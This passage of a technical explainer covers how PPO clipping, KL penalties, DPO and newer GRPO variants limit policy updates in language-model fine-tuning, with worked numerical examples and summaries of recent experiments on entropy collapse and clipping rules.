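# How preference-based fine-tuning limits policy updates in language models

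## What does it mean to limit a policy update, and why is a limit needed?

Preference fine-tuning is the stage of language-model training in which developers adjust a model to give the kind of answer people prefer. It starts from a model that already writes fluently and makes many small changes, called updates, to the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its outputs. Updates that are too small waste computing time. A single update that is too large, or a long run of updates in the same direction, can make the model repeat itself, produce nonsense that scores well, or fail at things it used to do. Most of the widely used training methods therefore limit how far an update can go, though they differ considerably in what they limit.

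### From a base model to a preference-tuned one

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, a model OpenAI described in 2022. The recipe begins with a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about one country's capital, it may write more questions about capitals. So developers first train it on example questions with good answers. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, and it produces the supervised model.

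Next, human judges compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. In much recent work, another language model does the judging. A prompt with its preferred and rejected responses forms a preference pair, and developers can use these pairs in two ways.

The older way is to train a reward model, usually a copy of the supervised model altered to output a single score for a whole response. Training fits the scores to the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers response *i* to response *j* is σ(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ), where *r* is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. The language model then writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely and the low-scoring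 ones less likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) are two well-known algorithms for this step.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the reward model and the sampling. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats DPO as a separate line of work because it replaces the objective that PPO, GRPO and their relatives share. A reinforcement-learning run keeps producing new responses as the model changes, whereas basic DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, so its training data doesn't show what the model has started to write.

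### Policies, ratios and advantages

A policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The model generates one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

The current policy is the model being trained. The behaviour policy, or old policy, is the copy of the model that generated the current batch of responses. The reference policy is a fixed model, usually the supervised one, that developers want the trained model to stay fairly close to.

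The current policy and the behaviour policy are normally identical at the first gradient step on a new batch. They differ after that because generating responses takes a lot of computation, so developers want more than one step from each batch; Lambert says one to four steps is common. They can also differ because some machines generate responses while others train the model, so the responses come from an outdated version. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) therefore extends the term "behaviour policy" to any distribution that supplied the data, including a store of old responses. Training on responses from a model that differs from the current one is called off-policy training. In practice, it is a matter of degree. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes "strictly on-policy" algorithms, which need generation and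 training to stay synchronised, from "weakly on-policy" ones such as GRPO, which process more data by letting the two run in parallel.

The importance ratio measures the gap between two policies on a single token or response, by dividing its probability under the current policy by its probability under the behaviour policy. A ratio of 2 means that the current policy is twice as likely to produce that token or response. Algorithms use the ratio to reweight old samples so that they can stand in for new ones.

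The advantage measures how much better a token or response did than a baseline. Shen and colleagues define it as the expected return after choosing a token minus the expected return before that choice. A positive advantage pushes the token's probability up, and a negative one pushes it down. When each response has only one score, an algorithm can use the average score of other responses to the same prompt as the baseline.

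Two further measures compare whole distributions. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which equals the probability mass that has moved. The KL divergence from *P* to *Q* is the average under *P* of log(*P*/*Q*). It is zero when the two distributions match, and it generally changes when *P* and *Q* are swapped. Under Pinsker's inequality, the square of the total variation is at most half the KL divergence, so a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this inequality to pass from one measure to the other. A small total variation does not guarantee a small KL divergence. If a token's probability falls from 0.01 to almost zero, only 0.01 of mass has moved, but the KL divergence from old to new grows without bound as the new probability approaches zero.

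### One update over three tokens

Suppose the model has only three possible next tokens, A, B and C. A earns a reward of 1, and B and C earn 0. The old policy chooses A half the time, so the average reward is 0.5. Subtracting this average from each reward gives an advantage of +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B and C. One round of training produces the following change.

| Token | Old probability | New probability | Importance ratio | Change |
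|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 | +0.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.05 |

The average reward rises to 0.6. Total variation is half of 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05, which is 0.10: a tenth of the probability has moved. The KL divergence from old to new is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.25) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.15) ≈ 0.021.

Pinsker's inequality holds here with little to spare, since 0.10 squared is 0.010 and half of 0.021 is about 0.0105.

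The average distance of the ratios from 1, weighted by the old probabilities, is exactly twice the total variation. In this example it is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.167 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.20. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on this identity in its proofs. The identity holds for the average over all tokens, but a training run computes the ratio only for the token that the old policy sampled, so the same update gives a ratio of 1.20 if that token was A and 0.75 if it was C.

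### Four things a method can bound

One way to limit a policy update is to limit the weight on each sample's gradient. The gradient gives a direction in which to change the parameters, and the weight scales that change. A method can cap the weight or, as DPO's loss does, reduce it as the example becomes well fitted, which is called saturation. Both approaches limit how much one sample can change the parameters in one step. Neither determines how far the policy ends up moving, because small changes in the same direction add up.

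PPO's clipping removes a sample's contribution once the sampled token's ratio has moved too far in the direction that the advantage favours. A typical interval is 0.8 to 1.2. In the example, A is at the upper edge of that interval and C is below the lower one. But the ratio on a sampled token doesn't measure how the probabilities of the unsampled tokens have changed. All of a model's outputs depend on the same parameters, so training on other prompts can also change this distribution. Suppose A stays at 0.50 while B drops to 0.05 and C rises to 0.45. If a batch sampled only A, the ratio would be exactly 1.00, but the total variation would be 0.25, well over double that of the original update. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) makes the related point that an update can bring the sampled ratio closer to 1 while moving the whole distribution further from the old one.

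A method can instead limit the change in the whole distribution by putting a ceiling on the total variation or the KL divergence. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026), the total variation, summed over every position in a response and averaged over responses from the behaviour policy, must stay below a chosen number. This is closer to what one wants to control, but calculating it exactly requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which can contain tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. This kind of ceiling also restarts with each new batch.

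**Drift from the starting model.** Drift is the accumulated distance from the starting model, whereas step size is the distance from the behaviour policy in one round of updates. Small steps can add up to a large drift. If A's probability goes from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 over four rounds, each round moves 0.10 of probability mass and A's ratio never exceeds 1.20, but the policy ends 0.40 from where it started. The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty equal to a coefficient β times the KL divergence between the current policy and the reference policy. The penalty discourages drift but sets no hard maximum, and Lambert describes much of the work in this area as a question of how to use a "KL budget". Controlling drift does not control step size. Two policies can each be 0.20 from the reference in total variation but 0.40 from each other, so an update from one to the other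 would be a very large step that leaves the drift unchanged.

Some methods use more than one of these limits. When developers apply PPO to language models, they typically combine clipping with a reference penalty, which Lambert calls double regularization.

### What goes wrong without a limit

One reason for a limit is that samples become stale when they are reused, because the policy has moved away from the behaviour policy that wrote them. PPO and its relatives improve the policy by raising a substitute for the true objective: the ratio times the advantage, summed over tokens and averaged over the sampled responses. The substitute reweights each token but leaves the text before it and the advantages as they were under the behaviour policy. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* describes it as a first-order approximation that guarantees improvement only inside a trust region,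 the set of policies close enough to the behaviour policy for its samples to be a reliable guide. Outside that region the estimate is noisy and can be badly wrong. If the current policy gives probability 0.5 to a token that the behaviour policy gave 0.001, a thousand samples contain that token about once, with a ratio of 500. Tülu 3, an open training recipe that used PPO to reward correct answers, made four passes over each batch for its two smaller models but, Lambert reports, only one for the 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable.

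A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy trained hard to maximize its score will learn to exploit its errors. The score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses peaks and then declines. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preference data in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained a policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the reward model used for training stopped carrying over to the other.

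Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. In the three-token example, it falls from 1.03 to 0.94 in one round. In entropy collapse, it falls quickly and keeps falling, until the model produces nearly the same response every time and stops exploring. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), which concerns tasks with automatically checked answers, lists two harms: the model discovers fewer potentially correct solutions, and training becomes less effective. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a single run with a search agent in which entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and exploration stopped. It attributes this to a feedback loop in which rewarding winning responses concentrates the distribution, making the same responses more likely to come up again. Small steps slow this loop but don't stop it. The number of gradient steps per batch probably matters too, and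 the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) includes it among the settings its developers varied to look for ways to prevent collapse.

A loss that depends only on the gap between two responses can improve while both become less likely. If the preferred response falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and the rejected one from 0.10 to 0.01, the preferred response becomes five times as likely as the rejected one, but its own probability has halved. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, which nobody has judged. Lambert says that this happens under DPO, but that its exact practical effect is not well known.

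Forgetting is the loss of abilities that the model had before fine-tuning. Lambert cites experiments in which forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the trained model and the initial one.

### Limits that every method shares

Even a method with none of these devices has a learning rate. At each step, the optimiser multiplies the gradient (the direction of steepest improvement) by a small positive number, the learning rate, and adds the result to the parameters. In the simplest optimiser, halving the learning rate halves the change in the parameters. Many texts call the learning rate the "step size", but it is a different quantity from the distance between two policies.

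The learning rate can determine whether a method works. The DPO paper appeared in May 2023, but by Lambert's account, no clearly influential model was trained with the method for months. The models that changed this, including Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, all depended on finding a lower learning rate that worked better.

Gradient-norm clipping is the other common safeguard. Before each step, the training code shrinks the whole gradient if its length exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1 and a gradient of length 5, every component shrinks to a fifth of its size and the direction stays the same. Despite the shared name, this is unrelated to PPO's clipping. It protects a run against an occasional abnormal batch, but does less against a single abnormal sample, because a sample that dominated the gradient before the shrinking still dominates it afterwards. Most language-model training also uses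 an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so the length of the gradient is only loosely related to the length of the actual step.

Both safeguards act on parameters without measuring how the outputs change. Take a model with one parameter *w* that produces a certain token with probability σ(*w*). Moving *w* from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, a total variation of 0.23. Moving *w* by the same amount, from 6 to 7, raises the probability from 0.998 to 0.999, a total variation of less than 0.002. In a real model, the relation between parameters and outputs is much more complicated and changes during training. A learning rate that was safe for the first thousand steps may not be safe for the next thousand, which is the main reason to define limits on the policy itself.

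### Preference rewards and verifiable rewards

Many recent experiments on update limits, especially those on GRPO and its variants, use verifiable rewards, which are scores from an automatic check, instead of human preferences. Lambert contrasts two prompts. One asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, and scoring the response for clarity and helpfulness requires a learned reward model. The other asks for the sum of the primes below 20, and a few lines of code can extract the final answer, compare it with 77, and return 1 or 0. Unit tests can score programming tasks in the same way.

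The optimisation algorithm can be identical in the two settings, and some results should carry over from one to the other. The arithmetic of ratios and total variation does not depend on where the score came from, and neither does whether a sample is stale.

A reference penalty limits drift largely to stop the policy from exploiting a faulty reward model. Checking outputs against the right answer leaves much less to exploit, though a program can pass a thin set of tests without being correct. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have switched the penalty off entirely. That may be sensible for mathematics, but it is weak evidence that a chat model trained against a learned reward could do without the penalty, because the mathematics experiments removed most of the risk that the penalty addresses.

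The training regimes also differ. Lambert describes verifiable-reward training as making hundreds or thousands of passes over the same problems, which gives entropy collapse a long time to develop. A checker usually returns only 1 or 0, so all the sampled answers to a problem often receive the same score, which almost never happens with a reward model's continuous scores. An algorithm that rescales each score by the spread within its group will therefore behave differently on the two kinds of reward, even if every other setting is the same.

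## How does PPO's clip limit an update, and what does it leave unlimited?

PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses, and its clip determines which tokens still contribute to the gradient once the policy has started to move. Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO in 2017 as a substitute for their 2015 algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), that requires less computation. TRPO maximises the ratio times the advantage while keeping the average KL divergence from the behaviour policy under a fixed limit. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) explains that solving this constrained problem requires second-order information, which describes how the gradient changes as the policy's parameters change. PPO sets no limit on the KL divergence and relies on its clipped objective instead.

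For each sampled token, PPO maximises

min( *r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A* ),

where *r* is the importance ratio and *A* is the advantage. The clip function leaves *r* alone inside the interval and replaces it with the nearest endpoint outside. With the usual ε of 0.2, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

### The four cases

The objective's effect depends on the sign of the advantage and on where the ratio lies relative to the clipping interval. The last column of the table below gives the number that multiplies the gradient of the token's log-probability.

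| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped product | Clipped product | Objective value | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| −1 | 5 | −5 | −1.2 | −5 | −5 |

In the first row, a good token is already 50% more likely than it was. The minimum is the clipped product, which stays at 1.2 even if the ratio rises further, so the gradient is zero. In the third row, a bad token has already lost half its probability, and lowering it further likewise does not improve the objective.

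In the other two rows, the policy has moved the wrong way, and the minimum is the unclipped product. A good token that has lost half its probability is still pushed back up, with a weight of 0.5. A bad token that has become five times as likely is pushed down with a weight of 5, and at a ratio of 40 the weight would be 40. The objective doesn't cap this weight, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so a ratio of 5 is possible only for a token whose old probability was at most 0.2, and a ratio of 40 only for one at or below 0.025. Large weights can therefore occur only for tokens that were fairly rare under the old policy.

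A token with a negative advantage can still become more likely, because other samples push on the same parameters. Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, argue that GRPO makes this common because it gives every token in a response the same advantage. A sound opening sentence therefore gets a positive advantage if the response ends with the right answer and a negative one if it ends with the wrong answer. PPO normally has a value network, a second model that estimates the expected reward at each token. Liu and Chen expect this to make large negative advantages on useful tokens rare, but they did not test a version with a value network.

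### Capping the last case

Dual-clip PPO, which Ye and colleagues published in 2020 for training agents to play a multiplayer battle game, adds a floor of *c* × *A* to the objective when the advantage is negative, usually with *c* = 3. This raises the objective value in the last row of the table from −5 to −3. Liu and Chen's method, ABC-GRPO, clips the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2 whatever the sign of the advantage, then multiplies it by the advantage. It leaves out the minimum, which would select the unclipped −5 again, so the value in that row becomes −1.2.

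Liu and Chen misleadingly describe this as shrinking the update from −5 to −3 and then to −1.2. Those numbers are values of the objective, but the gradient is what moves the parameters, and by their own derivation it is zero wherever the clip is active. At a ratio of 5, the token therefore contributes no gradient under either dual-clip PPO or ABC-GRPO. The two methods differ in the ratio at which the clip takes effect. At a ratio of 2, PPO and dual-clip PPO both apply a weight of −2, while ABC-GRPO applies none.

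The drawback is that, beyond the cap, the sample no longer corrects a bad token that has become much more likely. ABC-GRPO also removes the correction in the second row, where a good token has lost half its probability, and its gradient is zero in all four rows.

The trade-off was worthwhile in Liu and Chen's experiments. They trained two small Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with a verifiable reward, using four optimiser passes per batch and changing only the clipping rule. The results below are for the 4-billion-parameter model on three competition benchmarks. Avg@64 is the average accuracy over 64 attempts per problem, and Pass@64 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 64.

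| Method | Avg@64 | Pass@64 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.5 | 59.4 | 0.036 |
| Dual-clip, cap 3 | 34.5 | 61.7 | 0.032 |
| ABC-GRPO | 38.3 | 70.3 | 0.39 |

The untrained model's Pass@64 was 61.1, so ordinary GRPO raised average accuracy but slightly reduced the share of problems the model could solve within 64 attempts. Adding only the cap on the last case to GRPO gave an average accuracy of 37.7 and a Pass@64 of 67.2, most of the full gain.

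Liu and Chen blame a small number of extreme tokens. The average ratio in training was 1.0002, and only 0.215% of tokens exceeded 1.2, but the largest ratio was about 40.5. Their other results do not fit this explanation well. Dual-clip PPO removes the gradient from every negative-advantage token with a ratio above 3, including the one at 40, but it did not improve average accuracy or entropy. Raising ABC-GRPO's own cap from 1.2 to 1.3 lowered entropy to 0.045 and Avg@64 to 33.7. Liu and Chen conclude that having a finite cap matters but its value does not, yet neither the cap of 3 nor the cap of 1.3 helped. If these results are sound, the tokens just above 1.2 matter more than the extreme ones, but the results may be unreliable because the training setup specifies one random seed and runs with a tighter interval of 0.9 to 1.1 crashed.

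### A ratio can leave the interval anyway

The clip removes the incentive to move a token's probability further, but it does not hold the probability in place. A single gradient step can carry a ratio from 1.1 to 1.5, because the code checks the ratio only before the step. After that, the token's own gradient is zero, but its probability can still move because gradients from other tokens change the shared parameters, and an optimiser such as Adam keeps moving those parameters in the direction of its recent steps.

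On the first step after sampling each batch, every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect, provided the generating and training software compute the same probabilities. That step follows the ordinary policy gradient, apart from sampling noise and imperfect advantage estimates. Later steps use increasingly stale samples, and the clip discards some of them. Döring and colleagues build their analysis on the first step and prove that the error from staleness and clipping is at most a constant times the distance the parameters have moved since sampling.

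That gives a rough account of what sample reuse costs. Suppose training uses *C* batches with *K* steps on each, at learning rate η. In an idealised version with exact gradients, the smallest squared gradient during the run is at most

2Δ/(η*CK*) + η²(*K* − 1)(2*K* − 1)*R*²*G*²/6,

where Δ is the gap between the starting policy and the best one available, and *R* and *G* are constants that depend on the problem. A small gradient means that the policy is near a point where no small change would help. The first term falls as *K* rises, because extra steps make progress without new samples. The second term is the price of stale samples. It is zero when *K* is 1, and going from four steps per batch to eight multiplies it by five. The theorem assumes a small enough learning rate and, like ABC-GRPO, a clip that ignores the sign of the advantage. It also leaves out any KL penalty. Nobody knows the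 constants for a language model, so the formula shows the shape of the trade-off without saying where the best *K* lies.

The clip may hardly matter when few steps follow each sampling round. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, removed the clip from GRPO while training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a verifiable reward. Training stayed stable, and the version with no clip ranked second of the five clipping variants they compared on mathematics benchmarks, in both average accuracy and Pass@64. They limit the conclusion to runs with few off-policy updates.

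Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping Bottleneck*, found that training was very sensitive to which tokens were clipped. They multiplied each ratio by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2. When they used the noisy ratio both to choose which tokens to clip and to weight the rest, entropy collapsed. When they used the clean ratio to choose which tokens to clip and applied the noise only to the weights, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition peaked at about 40%, compared with 37% without noise. The reward was again verifiable, and they repeated the experiments three times.

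These findings are compatible, because removing the clip keeps every sample, while randomising it discards some samples well inside the interval and admits others outside it, which is worse. Both findings suggest that the benefit of clipping depends heavily on which tokens it removes. Döring and colleagues remark that PPO's decisive advantages in practice are still hard to identify.

### Gradients that grow inside the interval

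A token can stay within the interval while its gradient gets larger. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) explains this in terms of logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. While the clip is inactive, the gradient on the sampled token's logit has size

|*A*| × π(1 − π)/π_old,

where π is the token's current probability and π_old its probability when sampled. The product π(1 − π) is largest at 0.5.

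If a token has an old probability of 0.90 and an advantage of −1, the gradient on its logit has size 0.10 at the first step. When the probability has fallen to 0.75, the ratio is 0.83, still inside the clip interval, and the gradient has roughly doubled to 0.21. It reaches 0.22 just before the clip acts, at a probability of 0.72, and then drops to zero. Until then, the gradient grows as the token's probability moves in the intended direction. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the gradient on the target token's logit has size 1 − π, which shrinks as the token becomes more likely.

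This growth affects only tokens that the model strongly favoured and is now learning to avoid. For a token with an old probability of 0.10, the gradient shrinks from 0.90 to 0.74 as the ratio falls to 0.8.

The paper connects this to convexity. A loss is convex in the logits if it is bowl-shaped, so that following the gradient downhill doesn't lead away from the minimum. The supervised loss is convex in the logits, but PPO's loss is not. In the PPO run that the paper plots, which used the clip throughout, the gradient norm was steady at first and began to oscillate after about 6,000 steps. Entropy then surged, the reverse of entropy collapse, while the probabilities of sampled tokens dropped sharply and accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell.

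The proposed replacement, Logits Convex Optimization (LCO), adds a multiple of the advantage to each old logit and trains the policy to match the resulting distribution. The gradient shrinks as the policy approaches that distribution. In the main experiments, the researchers scored responses with reward models they had trained by DPO on preference pairs. For mathematics, the preferred response in each pair was whichever one was correct. With Qwen-2.5-3B, the best-performing general variant of LCO averaged 60.8% on MATH500 over four seeds, compared with 55.4% for PPO. With Qwen-3-4B, the averages were 73.2% and 67.8%.

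On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges open-ended answers, the alternative to PPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 32.9% with Qwen-3-4B, compared with 27.2% for PPO. With Llama-3.2-3B, the two were nearly equal, at 25.6% and 25.8%. These results are mixed, and they are some of the little evidence on PPO's stability that comes from preference rewards.

The comparison also gave LCO more information than PPO, because LCO received an advantage estimate for every token in the vocabulary. When LCO had estimates only for sampled tokens, it still beat PPO on MATH500 by 63.3% to 55.2% with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, so the extra information doesn't account for the whole gain. However, LCO replaces the entire loss, so its success doesn't establish that growing gradients caused PPO's late instability.

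### Rare tokens and entropy collapse

The clip interval limits relative change, so common tokens can gain far more probability than rare ones. With an upper bound of 1.2, a token at 0.50 can rise to 0.60 in one round before its gradient stops, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. A token at 0.90 never reaches the bound, since 1.2 times 0.90 is more than 1. If a rare token should have a probability of 0.60, raising it from 0.01 takes about 23 rounds at the limit, and the token has to be sampled in each one. Meanwhile, tokens that are already likely gain freely, and the distribution narrows.

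The lower bound has the opposite effect. It stops the downward push on a badly scored token once its ratio reaches 0.8, which keeps some rare tokens alive. Jin and colleagues tested both bounds on their 7-billion-parameter model:

| Interval | Effect on entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.80 to 1.20 (default) | Collapses |
| 0.80 to 1.28 | Rises during training |
| 0.72 to 1.20 | Collapses furthest |
| 0.88 to 1.20 | Falls, but stays above the default |
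| No clip | Falls, but stays above all except 0.80 to 1.28 |

The two bounds together explain the last row, since removing the clip lets the probability of rare tokens fall as well as rise. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* reports a similar result, also for mathematics with a verifiable reward. A lower ε of 0.1 made entropy climb throughout training, while a value of 0.2 or more drove it rapidly towards zero.

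Entropy also depends on factors other than clipping. Jin and colleagues found that taking more gradient steps per batch made entropy fall faster under the default clipping interval and rise faster under the wider one. The extra steps raised training reward but added less than one percentage point to average accuracy on mathematics tests, and Pass@64 fell. Less varied training data also lowered entropy. In both their theory and their experiments, tokens with positive advantages were the main cause of entropy collapse.

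That is hard to reconcile with Liu and Chen, who blame tokens with negative advantages and kept entropy at 0.39 with an upper bound of 1.2. Perhaps both mechanisms operate and either remedy is enough in a given setup, but the experiments so far don't settle this.

### Ways to keep more of the signal

**A wider upper bound.** DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Yu and colleagues published in 2025, raises the upper bound from 1.20 to 1.28 and leaves the lower bound at 0.80. With this change, the same climb from 0.01 to 0.60 takes about 17 rounds. In *Learning on the Job* (2025), which used verifiable rewards, entropy fell steadily and test accuracy was poor with a bound of 1.20. With 1.28, entropy rose and accuracy improved greatly. DAPO also changes how it samples and normalises, and it drops the reference penalty, so comparisons of the full method with GRPO are weak evidence about the clip's effect.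 Liu and Chen tested the wider bound separately on their 4-billion-parameter model, where it raised Avg@64 from 34.5 to 36.5 and Pass@64 from 59.4 to 69.5. ABC-GRPO's lead in average accuracy over this version was not statistically significant.

The upper clip bound can be raised too far. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* reports that larger upper bounds led to sustained entropy growth late in training, and that accuracy suffered both when entropy grew out of control and when it collapsed. When outputs become too random, most sampled answers are wrong, so training has few correct ones to reinforce.

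CISPO, which MiniMax introduced in 2025, caps the ratio that weights each token's gradient but keeps the gradient itself. With a cap of 1.2, a good token at a ratio of 1.5 would get a gradient weight of 1.2, where PPO gives it zero. A bad token at a ratio of 5 would get −1.2, where PPO gives −5 and ABC-GRPO gives zero. Every token still contributes to the update, and a large ratio can't make one token dominate it. The drawback is that updates keep pushing a token in the same direction after its ratio passes the bound.

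CE-GPPO, another method from 2025, also preserves the gradients of clipped tokens. It does this with a stop-gradient operation, which makes the software treat part of a formula as a constant when computing the gradient.

Mei, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations*, compared these methods as baselines for their own, training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with a verifiable reward. The model averaged 46.3% before training. CISPO brought it to 48.8%, GRPO to 50.3%, DAPO to 53.9% and CE-GPPO to 55.7%. CISPO and CE-GPPO both keep the gradients of clipped tokens, yet they scored lowest and highest of the four. Keeping those gradients is evidently not enough for a high score, though the baselines may not have been run with their best settings. At 7 billion parameters, CE-GPPO led DAPO by 67.3% to 65.3%. Mei and colleagues did not run CISPO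 at that size because of the compute required.

Yang and colleagues suspected that the clip discards useful tokens whose ratios lie just past the interval. Their method, near-boundary stochastic rescue, multiplies each such token's ratio by a random number between 0.9 and 1.1. If the result falls inside the interval, the token stays in the update with the new ratio as its weight. Otherwise, the usual clip applies. With an upper bound of 1.28, a good token stays in the update about 42% of the time if its ratio is 1.30 and about 24% of the time if it is 1.35. A good token with a ratio above about 1.42 is always clipped.

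Across three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the method reached 40.8% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 35.8% for DAPO. It also beat DAPO by 6.4 points on an 8-billion-parameter model, and beat GSPO, which clips whole responses, by 4.5 points on a 30-billion-parameter model. All the models were from the Qwen family, and training used verifiable rewards.

Yang and colleagues argue that the randomness itself helps. They compared it with fixed rules that reduce a token's weight smoothly as its ratio moves past the boundary, and the best of those reached 39.0%, 1.8 points below the random method. That gap is weak evidence, because each method had only three runs, with standard deviations of about 1.6 points. The evidence is stronger for letting near-boundary tokens back in, by whatever rule. The random method also adds a setting to tune, the width of the random range, and there is little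 guidance yet on choosing it for other intervals or algorithms.

### Five attempts with a search agent

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a project that tried several of these remedies. The project trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, using verifiable rewards. Version 1 was the run described earlier, whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070.

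Versions 2 and 3 added an entropy bonus, a constant reward for staying uncertain. A small bonus didn't prevent the collapse, and a large one made the outputs incoherent. Verma concludes that no constant setting works, because the pressure towards collapse changes during training. Jin and colleagues had more success with a bonus that grows while entropy is below a target and shrinks while it is above. In their mathematics runs, entropy settled near its starting level, and accuracy on AIME 2024 ended higher than without the bonus.

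Version 4 raised the upper clip bound, as DAPO does. Entropy fell more slowly and looked healthy for a few hundred steps before collapsing, so this version would have passed a short test. According to Verma, a wider bound lets the probability of good rare tokens grow faster but doesn't weaken the tendency to reinforce whatever already wins.

Version 5 added Clip-Cov, a technique from Cui and colleagues (2025). For each token, it multiplies how far the token's probability is above average by how far its advantage is above average. A large product marks a token that is already likely and that the update is about to make more likely. The code then removes the gradient for the 2 in 10,000 tokens with the highest products. Unlike PPO's clip, this can act on the first step after sampling, because it does not depend on the ratio. Entropy rose and fell by decreasing amounts, stayed around 0.73 for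 a time and was drifting towards 0.64 at step 750. Between steps 500 and 750, accuracy rose by 8.4 and 5.6 points on two question-answering benchmarks.

Version 5 also kept an upper bound of 1.28, so its success should be attributed to Clip-Cov and that bound together. Its entropy was several times higher than version 1's at the start, so either entropy rose early in the run or the versions differed in other ways. Verma used one or a few GPUs and few seeds, and drew the published entropy curves by interpolating between logged points. The sequence of versions is a useful record of how these failures look in practice, but it can't establish that Clip-Cov is generally better than a wider interval.

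### Reading clip fraction and entropy

Training software usually logs the clip fraction, the share of tokens the clip affects. A value close to zero means the clip has almost no effect, as expected with a single step per batch. A sudden rise suggests the policy is moving too far between sampling rounds, perhaps because the learning rate is too high or the samples are old.

Implementations define clip fraction differently. Some count every ratio outside the interval, while others count only tokens whose gradient the clip has removed. The second definition misses PPO's unbounded case, where the gradient is still active. An average ratio can also hide this case. In Liu and Chen's training runs, an average of 1.0002 occurred alongside a maximum of about 40. Logging the largest ratio separately for positive and negative advantages would show the problem directly. Clip fraction also changes meaning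 when the clipping rule changes. Near-boundary rescue, for example, lowers it by readmitting tokens, so a lower value doesn't show that the policy moved less.

Entropy also needs careful interpretation. A fall towards zero is a sign that exploration is ending, and Verma notes that the reward curve may look normal while this happens. A late surge can accompany a different failure, as in the PPO run with oscillating gradients. But a moderate decline isn't necessarily harmful. Jin and colleagues found that the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy over training was +0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark and −0.89 on a programming benchmark, where accuracy tended to improve as entropy fell.

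Comparing two runs by the step at which entropy collapses can also mislead, because a run that learns more slowly may collapse later. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026), which studies reusing old responses in GRPO, therefore compares runs at the same training score.

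## Does limiting each token's ratio keep the whole policy close?

Limiting each token's ratio does not reliably keep the whole policy close to the old one. PPO's clip applies only to the sampled token's ratio, which can stay near 1 while the probabilities of other tokens change. The theory behind TRPO has a stricter requirement, that the probabilities of all possible next tokens stay close to their old values, whatever text came before.

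### The guarantee behind trust regions

TRPO rests on a lower bound. A new policy's true improvement is at least the improvement estimated from old samples, minus an error term:

2ξγ*D*² / (1 − γ)²

Here *D* is the largest total variation between the two policies at any position, and ξ is the largest advantage in absolute value. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Language-model training usually doesn't discount, so γ is 1 and the formula divides by zero. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* therefore derives a version for responses of up to *T* tokens, in which ξ is the largest absolute reward and the error term is

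2ξ*T*(*T* − 1)*D*².

The square of *T* arises because the estimate includes the change in each token's own probability but leaves out the change in the distribution of the text after it. At position *t*, the ratio's average distance from 1 is at most 2*D*. The distribution of the remaining text has moved by at most (*T* − *t*)*D*, which contributes a factor of 2(*T* − *t*)*D*. Multiplying the two factors gives 4(*T* − *t*)*D*², and summing over all positions gives 2*T*(*T* − 1)*D*².

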